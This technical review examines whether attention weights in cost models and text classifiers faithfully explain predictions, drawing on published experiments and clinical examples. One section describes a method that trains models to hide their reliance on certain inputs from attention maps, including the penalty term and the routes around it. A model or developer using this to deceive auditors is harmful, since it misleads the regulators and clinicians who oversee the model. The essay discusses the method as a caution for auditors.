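Deleting window k changes the trajectory cost by wₖ times the difference between the average cost of the remaining windows and cₖ. If all step costs lie between 0 and 1, the change cannot be larger than the weight, so deleting a window with a weight of 0.02 moves the trajectory cost by at most 0.02. In this simple case, a low weight can rule out a large effect, so it is better evidence than a high weight, which does not establish one.

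Small changes in attention can rank the windows differently than deletion does. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) studies models that label a microscope slide by weighting and combining many small patches of it. It shows that if the classifier is linear, a small change in the attention score of patch k (the number that goes into softmax) changes the output at a rate of wₖ(cₖ − C), in the notation used here. For the four windows, the rates are −0.105, 0.118, −0.022 and 0.009. Window 2 has a slightly larger rate than window 1 in absolute value, but deleting window 1 has the larger effect, and both rankings are correct because they describe different interventions.

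The same difference between a value and the weighted average appears in a theorem by Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. They calculated the gradient of a text classifier with one attention layer. The gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in each word's representation. Every term in it contains the word's attention weight as a factor, which partly explains why weights often correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. But the other factors can reverse the gradient's sign or cancel the word's influence.

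### Where the formula stops being exact

The formula assumes one set of weights from one query, but the Preference Transformer and the Constraint Transformer average the sets from all the steps' queries. Deleting a step also removes its query, and each remaining query rescales its weights separately. The resulting error in the formula can be small. For the three-step segment that scored 0.8 in the previous section, the formula gives a score of 1.25 after the second step is deleted, and the correct score is 1.32.

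The formula's error can also be large. Suppose three windows have step costs of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The query from window 1 puts 96% of its weight on window 3, the other two queries put 96% on window 2, and every query splits the remaining 4% equally. The average weights are then 0.02, 0.65 and 0.33, and the cost C is 0.37. Deleting window 1 lowers C to 0.12, whereas the formula predicts almost no change. C falls because window 1 supplied the only query that put most of its weight on window 3.

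This means a low weight doesn't limit how much a window can matter, since its query can also affect how much attention the other windows receive. Fang and colleagues generate violating trajectories that are ten windows long, so each window's query supplies one of the ten values averaged into every weight. An analyst can look for this effect by plotting each query's weights separately before averaging them.

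The formula also assumes that the step costs stay fixed when a window is deleted. But each step cost depends on earlier windows, so deleting an early window changes the later costs, as well as the keys and queries that produce the weights. If a patient has been on 0.5 micrograms of vasopressor since window 2, deleting windows 2 and 3 makes the dose in window 4 look like a sudden jump. The formula is most reliable for the last window, because removing it leaves every other step cost unchanged, and least reliable for the first.

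### Equal costs from different weights

The four-window patient would also have a trajectory cost of 0.31 if all the weights were 0.25 and the step costs were 0.20, 0.72, 0.16 and 0.16. Any set of positive weights will do, as long as each step cost changes in inverse proportion to its weight. The contributions stay the same, but the heat map goes from one dominant window to none. (The two versions do respond differently to deletion. Without window 1, the equal-weight version gives 0.35 instead of 0.52.)

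This works for a single trajectory. To do the same for every patient, a model must set each new step cost to wₜcₜ divided by the new weight, and wₜ depends on the entire trajectory. A model whose step costs can also depend on the entire trajectory could do this, but the Constraint Transformer generally could not, because its step costs can depend only on the past.

Another recipe avoids that restriction when all trajectories have the same length H. Let Cₜ be the model's cost for the first t windows alone, with C₀ = 0. Each window gets a weight of 1/H and a step cost of H(Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁), which is H times the change in predicted cost when that window is added. When the weighted step costs are summed, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the original cost. With one unchanging query, the running cost of the four-window patient is 0.10, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.31, so the changes are 0.10, 0.23, −0.03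 and 0.01.

So once step costs can depend on history, the weights add nothing to what a sufficiently flexible model can represent for trajectories of a fixed length, though they may still make learning easier. For every model with sharply peaked weights there is, in principle, another with flat weights and identical predictions. Both fit the training data equally well, because the objective that Fang and colleagues use depends only on the trajectory cost C. Whether a trained model represents danger with a high weight or a high step cost depends on the architecture and on how training happened to go.

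A stricter kind of non-uniqueness holds the step costs fixed and varies only the weights. With the original step costs, weights of 0.34, 0.20, 0.44 and 0.02 also give 0.31, and the peak moves from window 1 to window 3. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when this is possible. They call attention weights identifiable if the output of the attention calculation determines them uniquely. The weights have to satisfy one equation for each number in the output, plus one more because they add up to 1. If the sequence is longer than that, some weights can change without affecting the output. The number of independent ways to change them is at least

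d_s − d_v − 1,

where d_s is the length of the sequence and d_v is the number of entries in each value. Brunner and colleagues also prove that the altered weights can generally remain positive, as softmax weights must.

Each value in BERT, the language model they studied, has 64 entries, so the attention weights for short sentences are unique. But the value in a cost model with a weighted-sum layer is a single number, so different weights can give the same output once there are three steps. The weights can change without affecting the output in two independent ways for the four-window patient, eight for a ten-window trajectory, and 98 for a 100-step robot segment.

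Brunner and colleagues propose using effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. They found that it resembles the raw weights less as sequences get longer. This remedy fails for a cost model because the values are single numbers, so the effective weights are always the step costs multiplied by a constant. For the four windows they are 0.03, 0.27, 0.06 and 0.12, which a reader could already get from the step-cost curve. These weights also don't add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a version whose weights do, for readers who want proportions.

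*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this analysis ignores how the model produces its weights, and that the size of the keys also matters. It suggests choosing value vectors large enough for the sequences being explained. That is sensible for text, but to follow it, a cost model would have to give up the single cost per step that makes its last layer readable.

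The actual weights can be read from the model, so the claim that window 1 had half the weight still stands. But non-uniqueness undermines the inference that the model predicted 0.31 because of that weight, since it would have predicted 0.31 with most of that weight elsewhere.

### Counting the values as well as the weights

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), which brought this kind of weighted sum to medical images, presented the weights as insight into how much each part of an image contributed to its label. *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) analyzes the same design and corrects this interpretation, showing that a patch's contribution depends on both its weight and the prediction the model would make from that patch.

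Inside a language model, the value at each position is a list of numbers, or vector, so its length and direction matter as well as its weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured both the weights and the lengths of the vectors being weighted, using BERT and 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives remarkably high weights to commas, full stops and the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these positions mostly have short vectors, so little information comes from them. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary words it was close to zero (−0.06).

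Their results support the earlier explanation that softmax weights must add up to 1, so when part of the model has nothing to collect, its weight still has to go somewhere, and a position with almost no content is a convenient place. Brunner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that the peak on the separator largely disappears from effective attention.

The weights in a cost model must also sum to 1, whether a stay in intensive care was uneventful or fatal, so some window will have the highest share even in an uneventful stay. If every step cost doubled, the trajectory cost would double and no weight would change. Comparing two patients' highest weights therefore gives no information about which of them was in more danger.

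*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) also accounts for direction. Its measure multiplies the attention weight by the length of the value vector relative to the output, and by the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output, which is negative if the value vector points away from the output. A token's contribution can therefore be negative, and the contributions of all tokens add up to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the first token (a word or piece of a word) received on average 71% of the attention but made 14% of the contribution. Among later tokens, attention alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution, and attention combined with direction explained 83%.

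They also tested the measure by setting the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recording how much worse the model predicted text. On a set of mathematics problems, doing this to tokens with high contribution weights worsened predictions more than doing it to tokens with high attention weights, in all four language models tested. This is good evidence that contribution weights are the better guide to which tokens a language model uses.

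For a cost model, the measure simplifies to wₜcₜ/C. The four windows get 16%, 58%, 13% and 13%, so window 2 correctly ranks first. But deleting window 1 has the largest effect of all, and its small positive share makes it look like a mild addition to the danger. A contribution measures how much of the total came through a window, not what the total would be without it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found something similar with the first token, whose value tends to point away from the others. It contributed little, but it limited the influence of other tokens, and the model's predictions got steadily worse as they shrank its value towards zero.

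Contributions also depend on where the cost scale starts. Adding 1 to every step cost adds 1 to the cost of every trajectory, because the weights add up to 1. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two trajectory costs, so a cost model trained on preferences would fit the data equally well after the shift. But the contributions of the four windows become 0.55, 0.38, 0.24 and 0.14, and window 1 now ranks first, so the ranking by contribution is partly arbitrary for such a model. The quantity wₜ(cₜ − C), which measures each step against the average, is a better choice for a plot because it has the right sign and doesn't change under the shift. The Constraint Transformer doesn't have this problem in the same way, because its training objective uses the logarithm of C and a shift would change the fit.

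Chraki and colleagues tested attention weights on a task with known answers. They labelled sets of handwritten digits by a rule that determined whether each digit supported or counted against the label. One of their comparison models computes both an attention weight and a signed score for each digit. In a task with four labels, the signed scores reached 77 out of 100 on a measure covering both kinds of evidence, and the attention weights reached 53. For supporting evidence alone, attention did at least as well (82 against 76, though results varied between training runs by more than this gap). In a simpler task with two labels, the two methods were close on both measures. The weights were reasonably good at finding digits that supported the label but poor at separating them from digits that counted against it.

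### Combining heads and layers

A full transformer has several layers, each with several attention heads. Anyone who draws a single heat map has to combine the heads' weights, and the method they choose can affect the map more than the model does.

Researchers usually combine the heads within a layer by averaging their weights or by taking the highest weight that any head gives to a position. Lopardo and colleagues point out that these methods can produce very different explanations. Many researchers use only the last layer. The alternative is attention rollout, which is meant to trace information back to the input. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to represent the part of each position that passes through unchanged, and then multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers.

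Suppose a model has two layers and two windows. In the first layer, window 2 puts 80% of its attention on window 1 and 20% on itself. In the last layer, window 2 puts 10% on window 1 and 90% on itself. Last-layer attention gives window 1 a score of 0.10. Rollout gives it 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.43, because the last layer's input at window 2 already contains much of window 1.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) scored each sentence of short texts by its average attention, its maximum attention and its rollout, using open language models that were answering yes-or-no questions about the texts. The average and the maximum were fairly similar, with one explaining between 67% and 96% of the variation in the other. Rollout was almost unrelated to both, explaining 5% or less of the variation in either. Two analysts could therefore honestly report the same model's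 attention on the same text and name different sentences as the most important.

Neither side of this disagreement is clearly right. In image models, *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that last-layer attention drifts onto the background while rollout accumulates noise from the early layers, and gets better results from a selected range of layers. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) reports that rollout concentrates on a few unimportant tokens and looks much the same for different sentences. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates how much a part of the input feeds into the result, regardless of which answer the model gives. Rollout also has no sign, so in a cost model it could not separate a window that raised the predicted cost from one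 that lowered it.

Another family of methods, relevance propagation, starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the attention layers and everything between them, so the analyst reads the resulting relevance scores instead of the attention weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as the advantage of these methods that they conserve the total at each layer, which attention weights alone do not.

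### How transparent a final layer is

Defenders of the weighted-sum design can fairly reply that most of these problems apply to attention deep inside a network. In the Preference Transformer and the Constraint Transformer, the weights come from the last layer and nothing transforms the result afterward, so attention rollout is unnecessary. The values are single numbers, so their direction is just a plus or minus sign. Multiplying the published weights by the step costs and adding the products gives the exact trajectory cost, which is impossible with the weights of a middle layer in BERT.

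This reply is right about the last layer, and it is a good reason to prefer such a design. However, it supports publishing the weights together with the step costs, not the weights alone. It also applies only to the last layer, which weights the transformer's internal descriptions of the windows rather than the windows themselves, and each description already mixes a window with its history.

Fang and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They added the attention layer because a step cost that depends on a long history doesn't reveal which earlier state or action raised it. But the layer assigns its weights to descriptions that also depend on that history. A high weight on window 6 shows that the description at window 6 counted heavily, but not which of the first six windows shaped that description.

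How reliably a high weight identifies the window responsible depends on how much the earlier layers mix information between windows. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT and found that a token's contribution to its own representation falls with every layer, although it usually remains the largest single contribution, and most of the rest comes from nearby tokens. If the same holds for a cost model, a peak in the weights will usually be at or near the window responsible. In treatment, though, a peak that is off by even one window can mislead. Suppose a patient receives a steady 0.5 micrograms of vasopressor, and someone enters the dose for window 5 as 0.05. The record then shows a tenfold jump at window 6, and the model gives that window a high step cost and a high weight. The heat map would highlight window 6, where the record is correct, even though the error is in window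 5.

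## Experiments that alter the attention weights

If many different weightings can give the same trajectory cost, the weights a trained model uses may matter a great deal to its predictions or hardly at all. Researchers can't determine which by algebra, so they have changed the weights of trained models and observed the effects. Most of these models classify text, so the weights apply to words instead of steps in a trajectory. None of the models scores danger, so the results apply to cost models only by analogy. The analogy is close for several of the experiments, which used MIMIC-III, the hospital database also used for the Constraint Transformer, although their models read discharge summaries instead of vital signs.

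### Shuffled and substituted weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news articles, questions about short texts and discharge summaries. Their main model was an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, followed by an attention layer.

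To test the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one based on the gradient of the prediction with respect to each word and one based on the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Across the tasks, average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the gradient ranking and from 0.05 to 0.44 for the deletion ranking.

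These averages may make attention look worse than it is. In one task, the model decides whether a discharge summary carries a diagnosis of diabetes. The summaries average 1,858 words, or about 1.7 million word pairs, and in nearly all of these pairs both words are unimportant, so their relative ranking doesn't matter. The attention weights could be highest on the three decisive words and still have a low τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge the problem but point out that the same noise affects the gradient and deletion rankings, and the average τ between those two is still more than 0.2 higher than between attention and either one.

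They also tried a simpler model, which processes each word on its own before the attention layer combines them, and the agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect the LSTM lowers the agreement because its representation of each word can draw on the entire text. The Preference Transformer and the Constraint Transformer also mix information between steps before the final layer, so the LSTM results are probably the better guide to them.

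To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often tiny, even in texts where one word had held a large share of the attention. For each text, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that differed by nearly the maximum possible amount. In one scathing film review, the model had put a high weight on "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01.

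Predictions that a patient had diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed them a lot, and the search rarely found very different weights that preserved them. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that are almost enough to identify the diagnosis. A cost model might behave similarly when a single reckless dose determines the score. A patient who deteriorates slowly over two days would be more like the film review, because the evidence would be spread over many windows and the model could detect it without any particular weighting.

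### Weights set to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, regardless of what earlier layers had done to those inputs. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews, choosing from five or ten possible answers. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked how the output changed.

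Removing the highest weight nearly always had more effect than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were close. This is evidence in favour of attention, but the effects were often small. Even when the highest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, removing it often changed the output barely more than removing the random one. In models that weighted whole sentences, neither removal changed the model's answer for 84% to 90% of texts, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

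Repetition explains part of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic. Intensive care records are also repetitive. A patient in shock for a day will have much the same readings in all six four-hour windows. Zeroing one window's weight may change very little even though the model relies on the shock, so a small effect doesn't show that the model didn't use that window.

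Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one at a time, highest first, until the model's answer changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few removals, but in many cases they had to remove the weights on a large fraction of the text. They also tried removing weights in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

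The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention, because gradients have a sign and attention weights do not. The gradient order starts with the items that most support the current answer, while the attention order also removes items that count against it. But anyone who reads danger from an attention map has the same problem, since the weights don't show whether an item supports the model's answer or counts against it.

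### Rival weights that a model can produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model and adjusted them separately for each text, so no actual model produced the substitutes. With 179 weights in an average film review and a single number as output, the search's success is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed tests that keep the model intact.

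The simplest test trains the same LSTM with all attention weights fixed at equal values. If it predicts just as well, the learned weights add nothing that needs explaining. Accuracy barely changed on two news tasks, and the paper excludes them from the debate. The table gives results for the other tasks as F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. The last three columns belong to a different test, explained below.

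| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia (acute or chronic) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews, full | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

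They then trained the LSTM eight times from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. The weights stayed much the same on single sentences from film reviews. On the diabetes task, they varied widely for patients without the disease, so some of the large differences that Jain and Wallace had found there were no greater than those between ordinary training runs. This makes sense, because a summary with no sign of diabetes contains nothing in particular for the model to attend to. The equivalent in a cost model is an uneventful stay, where the highest attention weight could easily fall on a different window after retraining.

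Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary to find rival attention weights that a model can produce. The adversary was a complete second model, trained to match the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. One set of parameters now had to work for every text. They measured the difference between the attention weights on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. On all four tasks, the adversary reached an average difference above 0.4 with F1 about the same as the original's. On full film reviews, the difference could rise to 0.62 without lowering F1, but on the diabetes task F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 when the difference reached 0.65.

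Their last test checks whether the weights contain information that another model can use. A simple network processes each word separately, then combines the words using weights taken from elsewhere. It performed better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights on every task, and better than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights for both kinds of film review, and on the diabetes task they lost most of the LSTM weights' advantage. The exception was anaemia, where the adversary's weights were closer to the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights therefore do identify words that matter to the task, but this doesn't establish that the LSTM's own predictions depended on those words.

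Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, question how informative the trained adversary is. Because it has to copy the original model's predictions, including the mistakes, it is likely to learn the same patterns in the data and end up with similar weights, so the test may understate how different the weights could be. However, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The evidence that whole models can be trained to have different weights is therefore strongest for classification. A cost model reduces a whole trajectory to one score, so it resembles a classifier more than a system that has to find an answer in a text.

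Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, showed that when earlier layers mix the inputs, a high weight alone is poor evidence that the prediction depends on that input. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that trained models can reach similar predictions with very different weights, which they say should give pause to anyone looking for the one true explanation. But they also showed that learned weights aren't arbitrary and that the results vary from task to task. Nobody has published the equal-weight comparison or the repeated training runs for the Constraint Transformer, so there is no way to know whether its weights are more like those for diabetes or those for the news articles.

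Tutek and Šnajder also tried changing how the LSTM was trained. They penalised it when its description of a word differed too much from the word itself, or trained it to fill in masked words as well as classify the text. They report that such changes make attention more credible as a faithful explanation. A designer could tie each window's description to its own four hours in the same way, but tying them too closely would defeat the purpose of a model meant to take the patient's history into account.

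### Whether a highlighted input raises or lowers the score

All these experiments ask how much an input matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, asked in which direction. Their test takes the input with the largest explanation weight, removes it, and measures the change in the model's confidence in its answer:

ΔC = confidence with the input − confidence without it.

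If an input's weight is positive, the input supposedly supported the answer, so removing it should lower confidence (a positive ΔC). If confidence rises instead, the input counted against the answer, and the test records a violation. The researchers removed inputs in three ways (deleting them, masking them and setting their attention to zero) and averaged the results.

Raw attention had a violation rate of 31% on restaurant and business reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about images. Guessing "supports" or "opposes" at random would be wrong half the time, so the weights contain only a little information about direction. When Liu and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient, the rates fell to 2%, 3% and 6%.

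Liu and colleagues mainly blame the failure on attention weights never being negative, but their own breakdown suggests that this is only part of the cause. Multiplying the weights by the sign of the gradient alone gave violation rates of 16%, 18% and 27%. Multiplying them by its size alone, which still leaves every weight positive, gave 15%, 7% and 25%. So a good part of the failure comes from attention highlighting the wrong input.

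A claim that an input is dangerous is useless without the direction of the input's effect, though the direction may be a detail if the claim is only that the input mattered. Window 1 in the earlier four-window example would fail the violation test, because it had the most attention and deleting it raised the predicted cost. If the patient had received fluids in that window and stabilised, a hospital that used attention peaks to find treatments to avoid would list those fluids.

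The researchers also found that standard measures of faithfulness mostly miss the problem because they average over many highlighted inputs, so correct inputs ranked lower can mask an error in the top one. Violations became more frequent as the researchers added layers to the models, which is a reason to run the test on deep cost models even if shallow ones passed.

### Attention trained to match people's reasons

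If learned weights fall on the wrong parts of the input, one remedy is to have people mark the right parts and train the weights to match. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, tried this with a model that judges from a sentence how one party feels about another, or whether one party helps or harms another. Annotators marked the words that expressed the relation, and an extra training term pulled the attention towards them. The model's predictions improved by about 5 to 8 points on both datasets.

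On the first dataset, which covers attitudes in news reports, the researchers showed people the attention maps from before and after this training. People preferred the trained maps in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained ones in 18.0%, with the rest tied. To test whether the trained maps were also faithful, the researchers masked one word at a time and identified the word whose masking reduced the model's confidence the most. A reader who went through the words in order of attention would need on average 17 tries to reach that word, passing 69% of the total attention on the way, compared with an expected figure of about 50% for random weights. By this measure, the trained maps were worse than random weights at locating the word the model relied on most, even though people preferred them to the untrained maps.

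On the second dataset, about help and harm, the same training also made attention faithful. When the model predicted correctly, the most influential word rose from about eighth to second in the attention ranking, and 100 annotated examples were enough. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the annotations made the difference. Annotators had marked fewer than two words on average in the second dataset, often a single verb such as "hurt", compared with more than four in the first, including filler that the model did not need.

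This result matters to anyone considering asking clinicians to mark the dangerous windows in patients' records. Training with those marks might well improve the cost model, and clinicians would almost certainly prefer the resulting heat maps, but neither improvement would show that the predicted cost depends on the marked windows. If the second dataset is a guide, clinicians should mark only the window in which a dose jumped, not the whole day on which the patient got worse, and somebody would still have to test the trained model.

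### Attention trained to hide what a model uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put little attention on words that they were still using. The method takes one extra term in the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A),

where A is the total attention on a list of forbidden words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With half the attention on forbidden words, the penalty is 0.69λ. With 1% on them, it is 0.01λ. Nothing in the term stops the model from using the words, as long as the use doesn't show up in the weights.

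One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. The researchers reduced the number of female surgeons and male physicians in the data so that gender became a useful clue. An LSTM got 93.3% right when words such as "she" and "Mr" were removed from the biographies. With those words included, it got 96.4% right and gave them 50.3% of its attention. When trained with the penalty, it still got 96.4% right but gave them only 0.08%. BERT was just as easy to manipulate. In case an auditor checked BERT's attention heads one at a time, the researchers also trained a version in which every head gave the gender words almost no attention.

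The manipulation didn't always work. One task was to judge the sentiment of a film review with an irrelevant sentence added. When the forbidden words were the review itself, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's stayed at roughly 91%.

Models got around the penalty in different ways. An LSTM can pass information from a forbidden word to its neighbours before the attention layer. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to identify the gender of the person described, then set the remaining attention on gender words to zero. The LSTM still got more than 99% right. A simpler model, which couldn't pass information between words, had learned longer vectors for the forbidden words, so that even a small attention weight let a lot of information through. Its accuracy fell to about 50% when that weight was set to zero.

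A cost model could use both routes. Suppose its predictions rely on bursts of blood tests, and the developer knows that reviewers would object to a heat map that highlighted them. If the developer penalises attention to the windows that contain those bursts, a transformer could carry the information forward to the next window, where a drop in blood pressure might make the attention peak look sensible. It could also raise the step costs of the penalised windows to make up for their lower weights. Capping step costs at 1 would mostly block the second route but leave the first one open.

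To test whether people would notice the manipulation, the researchers showed three graduate students biographies with words highlighted according to attention and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's, although both models relied on gender. They also rated how well the highlights captured the factors behind each model's predictions on a scale from 1 to 4, giving the ordinary model 3.00 and the manipulated one 2.67. An adversary built with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00, because it tended to put all its attention on one meaningless word. Three students is a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly, and there is no obvious reason why a larger group would have detected the manipulation.

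Pruthi and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could mislead regulators in this way. When the developer supplies the attention maps, a lack of attention on a suspicious input is therefore no evidence that the model does not use it. An honest developer can also mislead regulators by accident. Weights can vary between training runs, so a team that trains eight equally accurate cost models and keeps the one whose heat maps the clinicians like best has unintentionally selected for plausibility. The drop in accuracy when the gender words were missing exposed the reliance on gender, and an outsider can obtain such evidence only with access to the model or the data.

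### Interventions in 2026

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes how research on transformers has since moved from looking at attention to intervening on it. Researchers now commonly switch off whole attention heads and measure what the model can no longer do. Kadem and Zheng still consider attention maps useful as a source of hypotheses. They also note that interventions can mislead when components are redundant. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, and researchers have to remove both to see that the job matters.

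In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention instead of removing it. They made four language models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they thought might help the models keep track of context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24% in the models for which they report it. GPT-2 and a small Llama model showed no clear change in behaviour, and a larger Llama model seemed to get worse. In OPT-1.3B, losses at longer distances cancelled out small gains at short ones. The researchers conclude that average attention mostly reflects what a model does rather than causing it.

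The experiment only weakly supports such a broad conclusion. The 24% rise took the average weight from 0.0112 to 0.0139. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise only for words five positions back, and they tested each Llama model with two random seeds. The experiment also measured average attention across all layers, which differs from the weights in a cost model's last layer, where moving weight from a low-cost step to a high-cost one necessarily raises the trajectory cost.

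*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) is more informative because it tested the same mechanism in two settings. It examined a detector that protects voice-identification systems against synthetic speech and replayed recordings of a real person. The detector combines a large speech model with hand-designed acoustic measurements. Six groups of these measurements attend to 13 layers of the speech model, producing a 6-by-13 map of weights that appears to show which layers the detector relies on.

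The map barely changed when Won recalculated it on 200 random resamples of the test recordings. The rank correlation between versions was 0.99, and the same cell had the most attention every time. Won then removed each of the 13 layers in turn from the attention calculation and compared the rise in the detector's error rate with the layer's attention weight. For replayed recordings the correlation was +0.62, so removing a layer with more attention tended to raise the error rate more. For synthetic speech it was −0.28, which with 13 layers is indistinguishable from zero.

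In another intervention that suggests why, Won switched off the hand-designed measurements altogether. The error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed recordings but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech, so the detector handled synthetic speech better without the component that the map was supposed to explain. The attention in that component still followed a regular pattern, because the pattern depends on how queries match keys, which can stay the same whether or not the later layers use the result well.

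Even the positive result is imprecise, because it rests on only 13 layers. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. Resampling the recordings shows that Won measured the average map of this one trained detector precisely, but not that another detector trained in the same way would have the same map. Wiegreffe and Pinter used repeated training runs to address that harder question.

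Still, the contrast between the two settings matters in practice for cost models. A sepsis model's weights might be faithful for patients whose risk comes from sudden changes in dose, but uninformative for patients whose organs are failing slowly on steady treatment. If a hospital tested the weights on all its patients together, a good result for the first group could hide a bad one for the second. The heat maps would not reveal the difference, because they would look equally sharp for both groups.

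## Experiments that delete steps or inputs

Changing the attention weight on window 3 leaves that step in the input, so the model can still use the step's events through its representations of later windows. Deleting the step prevents this, so it tests the dependence claim more directly. Deletion is also easier to get wrong, because the gap itself can affect the model's output.

### The deletion test

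The analyst takes a trained model and some trajectories it did not see in training, and ranks the steps of each trajectory by attention weight. They delete the top step, or the top 10%, run the model again and record how much the output changes. For comparison, they delete the same number of steps at random or from the bottom of the ranking. Plotting the output as more steps are deleted gives a deletion curve. The wider the gap between the curves for high-weight and random steps, the better the weights identify what the model depends on.

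The effect of deleting high-weight windows is evidence about the weights only when compared with the effect of deleting random windows. Suppose a trajectory has ten windows and a predicted cost of 0.60, and deleting the two windows with the highest weights lowers the cost to 0.35, a change of 0.25. If deleting random pairs of windows changes the cost by 0.10 on average, choosing windows by weight accounts for the other 0.15. If random pairs change it by 0.24, choosing by weight makes almost no difference, and nearly all of the change comes from removing a fifth of the record.

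Innani, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Prognostic Risk Stratification of Adult-Type Diffuse Glioma Patients*, ran only the first half of this procedure. Their model predicts how long patients with a type of brain tumour will survive. It cuts microscope slides of the tumour into small patches, typically about 10,000 per slide, and combines them using attention. The researchers removed the patches with the most attention, 1% at a time, and measured the share of patient pairs that the model ranked in the right order. The share was 0.771 before any removal (chance is 0.5) and fell fastest as they removed roughly the first 20% of patches.

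They take the fall as support for the attention weights, but they did not remove random or low-attention patches for comparison, and they acknowledge that removing any tissue may have caused some of the fall. This is a serious possibility because, averaged over the image encoders they tried, models that weighted every patch equally ranked patients as well as models with the chosen attention design (0.742 for both). The useful information therefore seems to be spread widely over the slides, and losing the most-attended fifth of a slide may be little worse than losing any other fifth.

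### What takes the place of a deleted step

Most models need input of a fixed form, so deleting a step usually means overwriting it, often with zeros. A blood pressure of zero means the patient has no circulation. If the developers have rescaled each measurement so that zero is the average, a patient in shock seems to recover completely for four hours and then relapse. No real record looks like that. The main objection to deletion tests is that the model's output may jump because the input is strange, regardless of what information the window contained.

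The objection matters especially for the Constraint Transformer, which is designed partly to recognise sudden changes in dose. Zeroing a window in the middle of a steady infusion creates two sudden changes, so a deletion meant to test the effect of removing danger can add danger. Cutting out the window and joining the windows on either side avoids invented values, but those two windows may differ more than real neighbours do.

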